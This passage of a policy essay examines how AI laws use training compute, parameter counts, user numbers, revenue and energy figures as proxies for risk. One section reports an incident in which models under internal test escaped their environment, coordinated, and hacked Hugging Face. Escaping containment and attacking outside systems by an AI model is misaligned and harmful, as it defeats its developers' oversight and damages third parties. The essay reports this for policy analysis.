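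Even the slower rate has had visible effects. The EU's threshold was meant to catch models like the original GPT-4, released in March 2023, which Epoch AI estimates took OpenAI about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, which matched or beat the original GPT-4 on most standard tests. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, less than a sixth of GPT-4's total and about a third of the EU threshold.

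### Reinforcement learning

Scaling laws like those Hoffmann and colleagues fitted describe pretraining. Reinforcement learning also counts towards the legal compute totals, but an operation used for it can improve a model's abilities much more than one used for pretraining, at least at first. A pretrained model has already learned a lot of mathematics and programming from its training text, and rewarding it for correct answers teaches it to use that knowledge over long chains of reasoning.

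DeepSeek built R1 on its V3 model and released it in January 2025. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's best public reasoning model of the time in mathematics and programming. Late training took about a fifth of R1's compute. With V3's pretraining included, the total is around 4 × 10^24 floating-point operations, less than half the EU threshold.

The same is true of OpenAI's models. In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5 and described it as its largest model. Its reasoning model o3 had weaker pretraining but far more reinforcement learning. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), GPT-4.5 scored 137 and o3 scored 149 on an index of capability tests that Anthropic maintains. The two models were tested under different settings, so the exact gap means little, but a ranking by pretraining would have put GPT-4.5 first. Later in 2025, Epoch AI concluded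 that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, because extra reinforcement learning was then a better use of money than a larger pretraining run.

Such gains are hard to spot in total training compute. If reinforcement learning takes a tenth as much compute as pretraining, and the developer then increases it tenfold, the total goes from 1.1 to 2 times the pretraining figure. The total less than doubles, though the model may improve greatly. But once reinforcement learning takes up most of the budget, another tenfold increase will raise the total almost tenfold, so this source of drift should weaken with time.

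The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. The index uses the same stitching method as Ho and colleagues. The change roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models. The timing doesn't prove that they caused it, but there was no similar jump in the growth of training compute that would explain it.

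### Distillation

A small model can acquire much of a large one's ability by training on its outputs. DeepSeek tested this while developing R1 by training two versions of an open 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. One went through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and solved 47% of the problems on a 2024 American mathematics competition. The other had no reinforcement learning but trained on about 800,000 samples that DeepSeek had produced mostly with R1, and it solved 72.6%.

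The second version also took very little compute to make. Even if the samples averaged 10,000 tokens, one pass through them would have taken about 1.6 × 10^21 operations, less than a thousandth of what Alibaba had used for pretraining. The EU's rules leave the teacher model's training out of the total. The practical reasons for this are sound enough, but it severely weakens the total as a measure of ability. Two models with identical totals can differ by a generation in ability if one of them had a strong teacher.

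Distillation requires a teacher model that has already been trained, so it explains how abilities spread to models below a compute threshold better than it explains how they first appear. A regulator that has watched the leading models closely should therefore have some warning of what models distilled from them will be able to do.

### Compute at the time of use

Developers and users can also improve a finished model's results, without changing its training compute, by letting it do more work on each problem. It can reason for longer, attempt a problem many times and keep the best answer, or run as a team of agents that divide the work.

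In December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation tested an early version of o3 on a set of visual puzzles. The model solved 75.7% of them at one setting and 87.5% when OpenAI let it use 172 times as much compute, although its training compute was the same in both cases. A regulator who wants to know what a model can do therefore also needs to know how much its users are willing to spend on running it, which varies between users. Later price cuts make the more expensive setting common without any further training.

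### Anthropic's disclosure

Defenders of compute thresholds could accept nearly everything above. They had always conceded that existing abilities would come to require little compute. But they expected the newest and most capable models to keep requiring the most compute, so that a high threshold would catch new abilities when they first appeared.

A disclosure on 4 December 2026 has damaged that expectation. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 operations. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and led some of the original research on scaling laws. He attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms and said public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too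 high. The LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) adds that many of the models used "considerably less" than 10^26 operations, and that Anthropic has since clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

Anthropic's disclosure gave no totals for individual models, and "most" leaves room for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that the statement is consistent with the company's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26. If so, the American threshold still covers the top of Anthropic's range but misses the models just beneath. The disclosure also leaves unclear how Anthropic treated synthetic data, which can change a total by more than a factor of two.

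Nesov's reply also shows how an outside estimate can go wrong. He had guessed that Anthropic pretrained some of its Opus models with 3 × 10^26 operations. He now thinks it probably used half as many chips as he had assumed, and 16-bit rather than 8-bit numbers, which halves the operations per chip. Together the corrections cut his estimate to about 7.5 × 10^25, taking it from three times the American threshold to below it.

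Under SB 53, a Claude model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations isn't a frontier model, so the law doesn't require a transparency report for it. Anthropic may still publish one voluntarily, and it has good commercial reasons to. People outside the company can't tell which models fall below the threshold.

Compute still matters to AI companies, and Kaplan continues to call it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by You, puts the company's bill for compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026 at almost $10 billion. At $2 a chip-hour, that would pay for about seventy training runs of 10^26 operations. Much of the money goes on serving customers, but some pays for experiments, which are how a company finds better algorithms. The EU's rules leave exploratory research out of a model's compute total,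 so a lot of the compute behind a model's abilities may appear in the company's accounts but not in any model's training figure.

### The Hugging Face incident

An incident in July 2026 had already put California's law under pressure. Two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and data sets. OpenAI disclosed the incident itself, and Anthropic and Meta reported similar escapes days later (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It emerged in August that OpenAI's agents had been communicating and collaborating with one another before the attack (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #79*).

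California said the hack didn't meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, its AI safety law, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", and most of the kinds it lists involve death, bodily injury or a catastrophe that has already begun. A stolen password or a copied database doesn't qualify on its own.

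The incident is poor evidence against compute thresholds, though critics sometimes cite it, because the hack would have been just as unreportable under a threshold of 10^25 as under one of 10^26. In August, OpenAI asked the state to have SB 53 cover frontier models during training and evaluation and require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. Constantin reports that OpenAI defined such incidents as bypassing a third party's security and compromising its confidential information. These changes would close the reporting gap without changing the compute threshold.

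Training compute doesn't measure the circumstances that made the models in the incident dangerous that month. They did their damage before release, as a group of cooperating agents with internet access.

### California's review

Governor Newsom commissioned a review of California's AI safety laws, and the Government Operations Agency published it on 18 November with advice from four outside experts. His announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), cites as context "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped test environments and attacked outside platforms.

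The review recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and that independent testers check models during training, development and deployment. It also recommends expanding incident reporting and giving the state the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

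If legislators take "all AI companies" literally, the 10^26 threshold will matter much less in California, because every company will owe the basic duties however much compute it uses. They will probably find this hard, because thousands of companies train some kind of model, and independent testing at every stage would be excessive for one that predicts retail demand. Someone will still have to decide which models get the expensive testing, and compute will again be the first criterion they consider.

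*Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will work with the legislature from January to implement the recommendations.

### 10^25 or 10^26

The most obvious fix is to lower the American threshold to the European one. American bills often set high thresholds, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS. At 10^25, the state laws would probably cover many of the Claude models that now fall below the threshold.

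How long the repair would last depends on how fast efficiency improves. If it improves sixfold a year, an ability that needs 10^26 operations today will need only 10^25 in about 15 months. At threefold a year, that drop will take about 25 months. If a legislature spent a year debating the change, much of the benefit would be gone before the law took effect.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who served as President Trump's adviser on AI, has objected that a threshold of 10^25 would cover start-ups. He has a point on cost alone, since a well-funded start-up can afford a $14 million training run. But the state laws mostly address this by reserving their heavier duties for developers with revenue above $500 million. SB 53 also counts only the compute that the company itself has used or intends to use, so a start-up that lightly fine-tunes someone else's large open model would not be covered.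 The objection is stronger in Europe, where a developer above 10^25 takes on the full systemic-risk duties whatever its revenue.

The regulator's workload is a better reason for caution. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models will have exceeded 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will have exceeded 10^26. The first range means roughly three to nine models for each of the 36 staff in the Commission's evaluation unit. But the forecasts depend on outside estimates of compute, and the real counts will be lower if those estimates are as inflated as Kaplan says they were for Claude.

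People disagree about where to set the compute threshold partly because they disagree about its purpose. If it is meant to catch a fixed ability, such as giving a novice working instructions for a biological weapon, it has to fall every year, because better algorithms let more developers reach that ability. If it is meant to catch the new abilities of the most advanced models, which no one has yet learned to defend against, it has to rise for as long as the leading developers' training runs keep growing. A single threshold cannot serve both purposes for long, but SB 53 includes both. It defines catastrophic risk by a fixed amount of harm and says that its definitions should pick out models at the frontier.

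### Covering only the top models

Some proposals would set the threshold relative to the leading models and regulate only the top 10 or 20. Hooker similarly recommended replacing fixed thresholds with a percentile of the models released each year. Kumar and Manning tested a rule covering any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast was that it would cover 14 to 16 models a year through 2028, with hardly any growth. That would suit small regulators, and start-ups would have little to fear from the rule.

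A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run works badly for a danger that appears at a fixed level of ability. Suppose the largest run used 10^27 operations, so the threshold is 10^26, and training a model with a dangerous ability also takes 10^26. If the largest run grows 4.5-fold a year, the threshold will be about 2 × 10^27 after two years. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, training a model with that ability will by then take 2.8 × 10^24 operations, less than 1/700 of the threshold.

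A ranking also requires compute figures for every developer in it. The American laws don't make developers disclose their compute, so a state could not compile the ranking, and a company planning a training run could not be sure of its place in it. A ranking would therefore fail the first of California's criteria, that people should be able to tell in advance whether the law applies to them. It would also have missed some frontier Claude models as easily as a fixed threshold does, if competitors were using ten times as much compute.

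California may soon use a list of companies instead. Attorney General Rob Bonta and Senator Josh Becker have introduced a bill aimed at the five fastest-moving AI labs, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). It would limit the share of computing power that each lab may devote to recursive self-improvement, and the state's emergency services office would adjust the limits every quarter. Because the bill restricts how companies use compute, the validity problem largely becomes one of deciding which work counts as self-improvement. Companies would have a considerable incentive to describe such research as something else.

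### Adding capability tests

Legislators could also keep the compute threshold and add tests of what a model can do. If the law covers models that exceed the threshold *and* show dangerous abilities, testing can exempt a large but mediocre model but can't bring in a capable one below the threshold, which is now the larger problem. To cover that model too, the law has to apply to models that exceed the threshold *or* show dangerous abilities.

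The second version is harder to run because somebody has to test models below the threshold. Testing them all would defeat the threshold's purpose, which is to narrow down which models need a closer look. A workable compromise would be a much lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 operations, that triggers only a short set of standard tests, with the serious duties depending on the results. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, an ability that needs 10^26 operations today would need less than 10^24 in a little over two and a half years.

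Anthropic has proposed going further and using a combination of measures instead of any single metric. Radar Digital reports that the company would test a finished model's capabilities, measure how well it can evade monitoring and how much AI contributed to developing new systems, and give independent evaluators access to the labs' internal processes. These measures are closer to what regulators fear than a count of operations is, but they are available only once a model exists, so a law that applies before training will still need a compute figure.

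### Who can change the number

Heim and Koessler's case for compute thresholds depends on updating them, but governments have made updating slow. An early version of SB 53 would have let California's Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the legislature removed that power while narrowing the bill to address opponents' concerns. Changing the 10^26 threshold now requires a new statute.

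The European Commission can amend its threshold by delegated act, but so far it has neither done so nor committed to a date or method. The threshold is still the one legislators set in 2024, even though they wrote in the Act's recitals that they expected it to change with the technology. The delay is less serious than it would be in California because the Commission can designate individual models below 10^25, but each designation takes staff time and can end in a dispute with the provider.

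The Commission has good reason to hesitate over changing the threshold. Lowering it would cover models that the AI Office doesn't have the staff to examine, and raising it would exclude some that are more capable than GPT-4 was when the Act was drafted. After the Commission decides, the European Parliament and the Council have three months to object to a delegated act and can extend that to six. At the sixfold annual rate, the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of about 2.4 in six months.

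Legislators could write the law so that the threshold falls by a fixed factor each year. Companies would know the figure years ahead, and legislators would not have to vote on each change. But the factor is hard to choose. Starting from 10^26, a threefold yearly reduction gives 3.7 × 10^24 after three years, while a sixfold one gives 4.6 × 10^23, which is eight times lower. Better estimates of algorithmic progress would narrow that range, but they require accurate training compute totals for individual models, which Anthropic and most of its competitors do not disclose.

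## Parameter counts, user numbers and revenue as stand-ins for risk

Besides training compute, the laws use a model's parameter count, its number of users and its developer's revenue. A regulator can learn things from these figures that it can't learn from compute, such as how many people a model reaches and whether its developer can afford to comply, but none of them is a good guide to how dangerous the model is.

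### What a parameter count measures

A model stores what it has learned in its parameters, so their number limits how much it can know. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which models could store roughly two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter. If a museum could have been founded in any year since 1500, storing its founding year takes about nine bits, or between two and five parameters.

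Li tested 93 open models, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on about 1,400 factual questions to see how closely knowledge correlates with size. The questions ranged from easy ones about capital cities to hard ones about the work of obscure computer scientists. Size accounted for 91% of the variation in scores, and newer models scored no higher than older ones of the same size.

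A parameter count is a fairly valid proxy for what a model knows but a poor one for how well it reasons. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, size accounted for only 52% of the variation among 30 models, and scores at any given size rose by about two percentage points a month. What a model knows also matters less if it can search the internet.

Under Recital 98 of the AI Act, a model should count as general if it has at least a billion parameters and has learned from a large amount of data by self-supervision, which means predicting parts of the data from other parts. The number of parameters is also the first factor listed in Annex XIII for designating a model with systemic risk. It probably appealed to legislators partly because developers choose it before training and often advertised it when the Act was being drafted. OpenAI's GPT-3 was known for its 175 billion parameters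 and Google's PaLM for its 540 billion.

### The Commission's eight models

The recital doesn't specify how much data is "large", so the Commission had to turn it into a test that companies could apply. The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) estimates the training compute of eight unnamed models with "approximately one billion parameters":

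| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10^22 |
| G | 2.6 billion | 10 trillion | 1.5 × 10^23 |
| F | 2.5 billion | 12 trillion | 1.8 × 10^23 |
| E | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| D | 1.5 billion | 18 trillion | 1.6 × 10^23 |
| B (images) | 1 billion | Not given | 10^23 |
| H | 1 billion | Not given | 6.5 × 10^23 |
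| C | 600 million | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10^23 |

Model A has the most parameters but took the least compute to train. Model C has less than a sixth as many parameters as Model A, but its developer trained it on eleven times as much text, so it took 1.7 times as much compute. Across the models in the table, compute varies almost ninefold and has little relation to parameter count.

The European Commission chose compute as its working criterion because it is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by training data, so a single threshold can account for both. The Commission considers 10^23 operations typical for a billion-parameter model trained on a large amount of data. A model with exactly a billion parameters would need about 17 trillion tokens to reach that threshold, more than Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. A model with ten billion parameters would need only 1.7 trillion.

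The recital and the guidelines can classify the same model differently. Model A has well over a billion parameters and was trained on trillions of tokens, but it used less than the guidelines' threshold of 10^23 FLOP of training compute. Model C exceeds that threshold but has too few parameters for the recital. The guidelines allow exceptions both above and below the threshold, so neither result is final.

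Compute may well be the worse guide for this pair. The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022 predicts about a quarter less removable error for Model A than for Model C, even though A used less compute. The prediction is rough because they fitted the formula to models trained on far less text, but Li's results also suggest that the larger model would store more knowledge. Switching to compute gave the Commission a simpler test, though not necessarily a more valid one.

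The threshold also depends on which models the Commission looked at. During the public consultation it proposed a different value, and its examples included several models below 10^23. It later dropped those examples because academic groups and non-profits had trained the models purely for research. A research purpose is a sensible reason not to regulate a model, but it doesn't affect how general the model is.

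### Which parameters to count

Parameter count is ambiguous for a mixture-of-experts model, which stores more parameters (its *total* parameters) than it uses on a given token (its *active* parameters). DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion total parameters and 37 billion active ones. Compared with Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters on every token, V3 is two-thirds larger by total parameters and less than a tenth of the size by active parameters.

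Active parameters determine the compute a model needs for each token, while total parameters are a better guide to how much it knows. In Li's tests on mixture-of-experts models, the total count accounted for 67% of the variation in scores and the active count for 41%. Annex XIII refers to "the number of parameters" without specifying total or active.

A parameter count also doesn't reflect how precisely each parameter is stored. Developers often store parameters in 16 bits, then round them to eight or four to make the model cheaper to run. Rounding to four bits shrinks Llama 3.1 405B from about 810 gigabytes to about 200, but the model still has 405 billion parameters. If a developer rounded to one bit, the model could not hold the two to four bits of knowledge per parameter that researchers have measured, and the count would overstate how much it can store.

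Distillation also makes parameter count a weaker proxy for risk, since a small model's total doesn't include the parameters of the teacher model it learned from. But *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) found that distilled models, and models shrunk by removing parameters, usually had less ability per parameter than the originals. That comparison predates DeepSeek's distilled reasoning models, which did much better.

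### How fast small models catch up

Xiao and colleagues measured a model's ability per parameter, which they called its density. They estimated how many parameters a reference model would need to match the model's test scores, then divided that number by the model's actual parameter count. In one of their examples, MiniCPM, with 2.4 billion parameters, matched or beat the 7-billion-parameter Mistral 7B about four months after Mistral's release.

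An updated analysis of 51 open models, published in November 2025, found that the highest density, or capability per parameter, doubled about every 3.5 months between February 2023 and April 2025, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. At that rate, a model with about 6.5 billion parameters could match a 70-billion-parameter model from a year earlier.

This probably exaggerates the progress in algorithms. In the 2024 version, Xiao and colleagues assumed that the reference model had trained on one trillion tokens, so a small model trained on 18 trillion looks dense partly because it was trained on more data. Its developer used more compute to train on extra text and so needed fewer parameters, as Model C's developer did. The trend also doesn't extend to factual recall, where Li found no improvement over time at a given size.

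Still, size had become a poor way to find the leading models by early 2025. Bommasani and colleagues' list of notable frontier models as of March that year included both Alibaba's QwQ-32B, with 32 billion parameters, and DeepSeek's R1, with 671 billion. A threshold of 100 billion parameters would have missed QwQ-32B, and lowering it to one billion would have caught both models but also ones small enough to run on a phone.

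### Checking a parameter count

Anyone can count the parameters of an open model by downloading it. For a closed model, the AI Office can ask the provider, which has to record the number in its technical documentation. Everyone else has to estimate it from prices, speed or behaviour.

Li's questions offer one way to do this, since a model that knows more obscure facts is probably larger. An early version of the paper put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at about 9.7 trillion parameters. Benjamin and Lawrence reran Li's code and found that it set negative scores to zero, contrary to the paper's description, and that 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate to about 1.5 trillion. They took the difference as a sign that the method was fragile, and didn't claim that their own figure was right. Li has since changed the scoring and says that estimates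 may be off by a factor of three in either direction. That is precise enough to tell a small model from a huge one, but not to enforce a threshold.

### User numbers

Neither compute nor parameter count measures how many people a model affects. Annex XIII therefore includes the number of registered end users among its criteria. It also presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU's internal market once it "has been made available to" at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. This presumption doesn't put the model in the systemic-risk class by itself, because the Commission still has to weigh it with the other factors. The European Parliament and Council's 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, did not change these criteria.

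Under the odd wording of the business-user test, a cloud platform with 10,000 European business customers has arguably made every model in its catalogue available to all of them, including models that nobody uses. The test also gives a bank with millions of customers the same weight as a one-person consultancy.

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes a better measure called reach, defined as the number of people who interact directly with a model. Röttger and colleagues worry mainly about bias. If a chatbot slants its answers about politics slightly, one conversation hardly matters, but millions of them could shift public opinion, even if the model isn't especially capable. They think such harms are less severe than those from dangerous capabilities but are almost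 certainly happening already.

User numbers are therefore a reasonable proxy for some of the systemic risks the EU regulates, which include effects on fundamental rights and society. They would be a poor proxy under the American laws, which target mass casualties and billion-dollar damage. Even in the EU they are an imperfect proxy, because the Act defines systemic risk as specific to "high-impact capabilities", which a popular but mediocre model may lack. Some of the duties that come with being classified as a systemic risk, such as protecting the model's parameters from theft, would also not make a chatbot less biased.

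A user count also comes too late for some dangers. OpenAI was still testing the models that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so the Commission could not have judged their risk by counting registered users.

### Counting the users

A company that runs a chatbot can easily count the registered users who send a model more than a few requests a month. For unregistered visitors, it can count internet addresses, though one person may use several. Counting users is harder when other companies' software sends requests to the model through an application programming interface (API), because one API customer may be a student running an experiment or a website with a million visitors.

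Röttger and colleagues would deal with this by making the website report its user numbers as well. Every company that offers a model to more than a certain number of people, probably in the thousands, would send the regulator monthly figures for each model. The regulator would add up the figures and treat a model's reach as relevant only above a much higher threshold, probably in the millions. The total would count some people twice, but Röttger and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible. They suggest collecting figures for several months before setting either threshold, because nobody knows how users are distributed across models. They leave open whether the AI Act allows the Commission to demand such reports.

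The proposal would also cover open models, because the companies hosting them would report how many people use the models, which the developers often don't know. It would miss people who run a model on their own computers, but Röttger and colleagues think there are too few of them to matter.

Outsiders can do little to check the figures. Downloads and search traffic measure popularity rather than use, and developers could inflate or depress some of these numbers. Surveys don't work well either, because the Act regulates individual models and most people know only the name of the product, such as ChatGPT. A regulator would need the company's usage records, or those of the cloud platforms that host its models.

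Bommasani and colleagues warn against letting companies decide alone whether a rule covers them. They point to an earlier AI law in New York that gave companies this kind of discretion. Hardly any companies reported anything, which left it unclear whether they were complying.

### Revenue

The $500 million revenue threshold for the heavier state duties is meant to identify companies that can afford lawyers, safety staff and audits. Revenue is the easiest of these figures to check, because auditors and tax authorities already examine it for other reasons. A private company might not publish its accounts, but a state investigator could still compare them with independent records.

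Revenue is a poor proxy for danger. Bommasani and colleagues advise against general measures of company size because small companies can build influential and potentially risky models, as DeepSeek showed. Such measures can also cover large companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. The state laws avoid this second problem by also requiring the developer to cross the compute threshold, so a supermarket chain with $50 billion in revenue isn't covered unless it trains a frontier model. But requiring both makes the first problem worse, because a small company with a dangerous model avoids the heavier duties however much compute it used.

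Revenue doesn't even measure ability to pay very well. A new company with $2 billion from investors and no revenue could afford fourteen training runs of 10^26 operations at the illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, but it wouldn't have to publish a safety framework. The laws are also based on revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2027 would face the heavier duties only from 2028.

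The cost of training would be a more direct measure. California's vetoed SB 1047 used a threshold of $100 million. But the cost of a given run changes with the market price of chip time. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^26 operations costs well over $100 million, but at $1.40 the same run would cost $97 million and fall below the threshold.

At current prices, the revenue test may not protect many companies that need it. A developer that can spend over $100 million on a single training run can probably afford to write down how it manages the risks. The test will make more sense if chips become cheap enough for a small company to reach 10^26 operations.

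## Estimated energy use as a stand-in for environmental impact

The energy figure that the AI Act requires developers to document is a proxy for environmental impact, not danger. Data centres accounted for up to 1.5% of global electricity demand in 2024, and the International Energy Agency expects their demand to double by 2030, according to the German network regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *Energy and resource efficiency* page. Electricity is much easier to measure than capability, since utilities have metered it for over a century, but the Act still accepts an estimate.

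### What the Act and the Code require

Annex XI requires the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model". If the provider doesn't know the consumption, it may base the figure on the computing resources it used, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI* page. The annex doesn't require a provider to install a meter or to ask its cloud company for a reading.

The phrase "of the model" could mean training alone or training and use together. The Code of Practice, a set of voluntary guidelines to help providers comply with the Act, uses the narrower reading. Its *Model Documentation Form* has a box for the energy used in training, measured or estimated, in megawatt-hours (MWh) to at least two significant figures. For the model's use after release, the form requires only the amount of computation in a benchmark task, such as generating 100,000 tokens. To estimate annual energy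 use from that figure, an official would need to know how efficiently the provider's chips run the model and how many tokens it generates in a year.

The public doesn't see the form. The AI Office can request the energy figure for itself or for national authorities, but it must give a legal basis and a purpose, and confidentiality rules apply to whatever it receives. Companies that build products on the model get some parts of the form, but not the energy figure. Customers therefore can't use the figure to choose the model that uses less energy.

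A provider may also enter "N/A" if it can't estimate energy use because a cloud or hardware company has withheld critical information, but it must then say what kind of information it lacks. *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act’s energy disclosure application* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who followed the Act through the legislature, complained to the EU Ombudsman that this exemption violates the Act.

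His complaint looks strong, because the same form requires the provider to state how many days of chip time it used and on which chips, and a provider that knows this can make at least a rough estimate of energy. The form's example includes 4 × 10^5 days on Nvidia A100s. An A100 draws at most about 400 watts, so those chips would have used up to 3,800 MWh, not counting the rest of the building.

The Commission told Lagodinsky that it could decide only whether the Code as a whole was adequate, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*. The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry in February 2026 and asked the Commission to justify that position.

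### From operations to carbon

An energy estimate usually starts from chip-hours. A developer can take these from its records or derive them from the operation count, as in the hardware method for training compute. The rest is multiplication:

electricity = chip-hours × power per chip × PUE

carbon = electricity × grid intensity

Power per chip should include the chip's share of the power used by the rest of the server, such as processors, memory and fans. *Power usage effectiveness* (PUE) is the electricity that enters the building divided by the electricity that reaches the computing equipment. At a PUE of 1.2, the building uses an extra 0.2 kilowatt-hours (kWh), mostly for cooling, for every kWh of computing. *Grid intensity* is the amount of greenhouse gas that power stations emit per kWh, expressed as the equivalent amount of carbon dioxide. *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption* (Fischer,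 2025) uses 0.38 kg per kWh for Germany.

Training Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, or about 26 million H100 chip-hours at 40% utilisation. If each chip and its share of the server drew one kilowatt and the PUE was 1.2, the run used about 32 gigawatt-hours of electricity, roughly what 9,000 European households use in a year. Generating that electricity on the German grid would emit 12,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

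An outsider would have to guess most of these inputs. The table shows what happens if every guess errs in the same direction:

| Input or result | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| Chip-hours | 21 million | 26 million | 35 million |
| Power per chip, with its share of the server | 0.8 kW | 1.0 kW | 1.2 kW |
| PUE | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| **Electricity** | **19 GWh** | **32 GWh** | **59 GWh** |
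| Grid intensity (kg per kWh) | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.7 |
| **Carbon** | **930 tonnes** | **12,000 tonnes** | **41,000 tonnes** |

Each input alone changes the electricity total by at most a factor of 1.7, but together the three change it by a factor of three. The three guesses are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If their errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and a more realistic range is 23 to 46 GWh. Utilisation and power also partly offset each other, because a chip that is waiting for data takes longer to finish but draws less power while it waits.

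Carbon varies far more, by a factor of about 45, mostly because of differences between grids. The low value is typical of a country that runs mainly on nuclear and hydroelectric power, such as France, and the high value is typical of one that burns a lot of coal, such as India. The developer knows where its data centre is, so it has little uncertainty about the grid. But the documentation form has no box for location, so an official who receives an accurate figure in megawatt-hours still can't convert it into carbon without asking where the electricity was used.

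### Water and local effects

Many data centres cool their equipment by evaporating water. At about a litre per kWh, which is close to Google's rate, the Llama run would evaporate about 32 million litres, or nearly thirteen Olympic swimming pools. Power stations also use water, which some company figures leave out.

Energy use is a weaker proxy for water use than for carbon emissions. Evaporative cooling takes less electricity than refrigeration, so an operator can lower its PUE by using more water. A data centre in Arizona that did this would report less energy use but put more strain on the local water supply. Using the same volume of water would have little effect in a wet part of Finland.

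The energy figure leaves out other local effects. In Memphis, residents have objected to air pollution from the gas turbines that xAI installed to power its data centre. Their complaint would be much the same if the turbines powered a more efficient model.

### How estimates compare with meters

Fischer tested the common estimation tools with an energy meter that cost less than €10. He plugged a workstation with one Nvidia graphics card into the meter, pointed a camera at the meter's display, and wrote software to read the numbers. He then ran 50 pretrained models on the machine, 30 that classified images and 20 that generated text. They ranged from about 2 million to about 23 billion parameters. He ran each image model for two minutes and each language model for fifteen, and averaged the results over three runs.

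He compared the meter's readings with estimates from two tools. The *ML Emissions Calculator* multiplies running time by a fixed power, 300 watts for this graphics card. *CodeCarbon* repeatedly reads the power that the processors report while a model is running. Both tools' estimates followed the general pattern of the meter readings but were off by up to 40%.

The errors were partly systematic. The fixed-power method overestimated energy use for small models and underestimated it for large ones. The most demanding model drew 534 watts, nearly twice the calculator's assumed figure. CodeCarbon's estimates were always too low because it can't measure components such as the power supply. A tool that always underestimates is easier to correct than one that errs in both directions, provided someone has checked it against a meter on similar equipment.

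An earlier paper on training, *How to estimate carbon footprint when training deep learning models?* (2023), compared four software tools with wattmeters on several machines, including hardware on Grid5000, a French research computing network. In two experiments there, CodeCarbon reported 96% and 80% of the metered energy, while experiment-impact-tracker reported 13% in one and 63% in the other. Part of the gap arises because some of the tools are designed to isolate the energy that one program uses, whereas the wattmeter records the whole machine.

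Software can also overestimate energy use. *Comparing energy consumption and accuracy in text classification inference* (2025) notes that CodeCarbon can't measure the cores of a central processor separately, so on a shared machine it attributes energy used by other people's programs to the program under test. The error is negligible for large language models, which run mostly on graphics chips.

Even a metered energy figure depends on what the developer chooses to count. *Evaluating the Energy Consumption of Machine Learning* (2024) compared eight energy figures with an external meter on four training tasks. One was calculated from the number of operations, the chip's speed and its rated power, which is very close to the method Annex XI allows. For its reference value, the study subtracted the electricity the machine uses when idle. That is sensible for comparing programs, but an idle server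 still uses electricity, and a developer that subtracts idle power will report less than one that doesn't.

None of these tests involved a data centre with thousands of chips. They probably overstate the error a large developer would make with its own records, since it has much better data on its servers' power use than a general-purpose tool does. The tests are less informative about a small developer that rents chips and looks up their rated power online.

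### Carbon with and without contracts

Companies calculate the emissions from their electricity in two ways. *Location-based* accounting uses the average carbon intensity of the local grid. *Market-based* accounting uses the carbon intensity of the electricity the company has contracted to buy, and counts certificates from wind and solar farms that may be far from the data centre.

The accounting method can greatly change the emissions reported for the same electricity use. For training Llama 3.1 405B, Meta reported location-based emissions of 8,930 tonnes. It reported market-based emissions of zero because it matches all its electricity use with purchases of renewable energy. Both figures follow accepted accounting rules.

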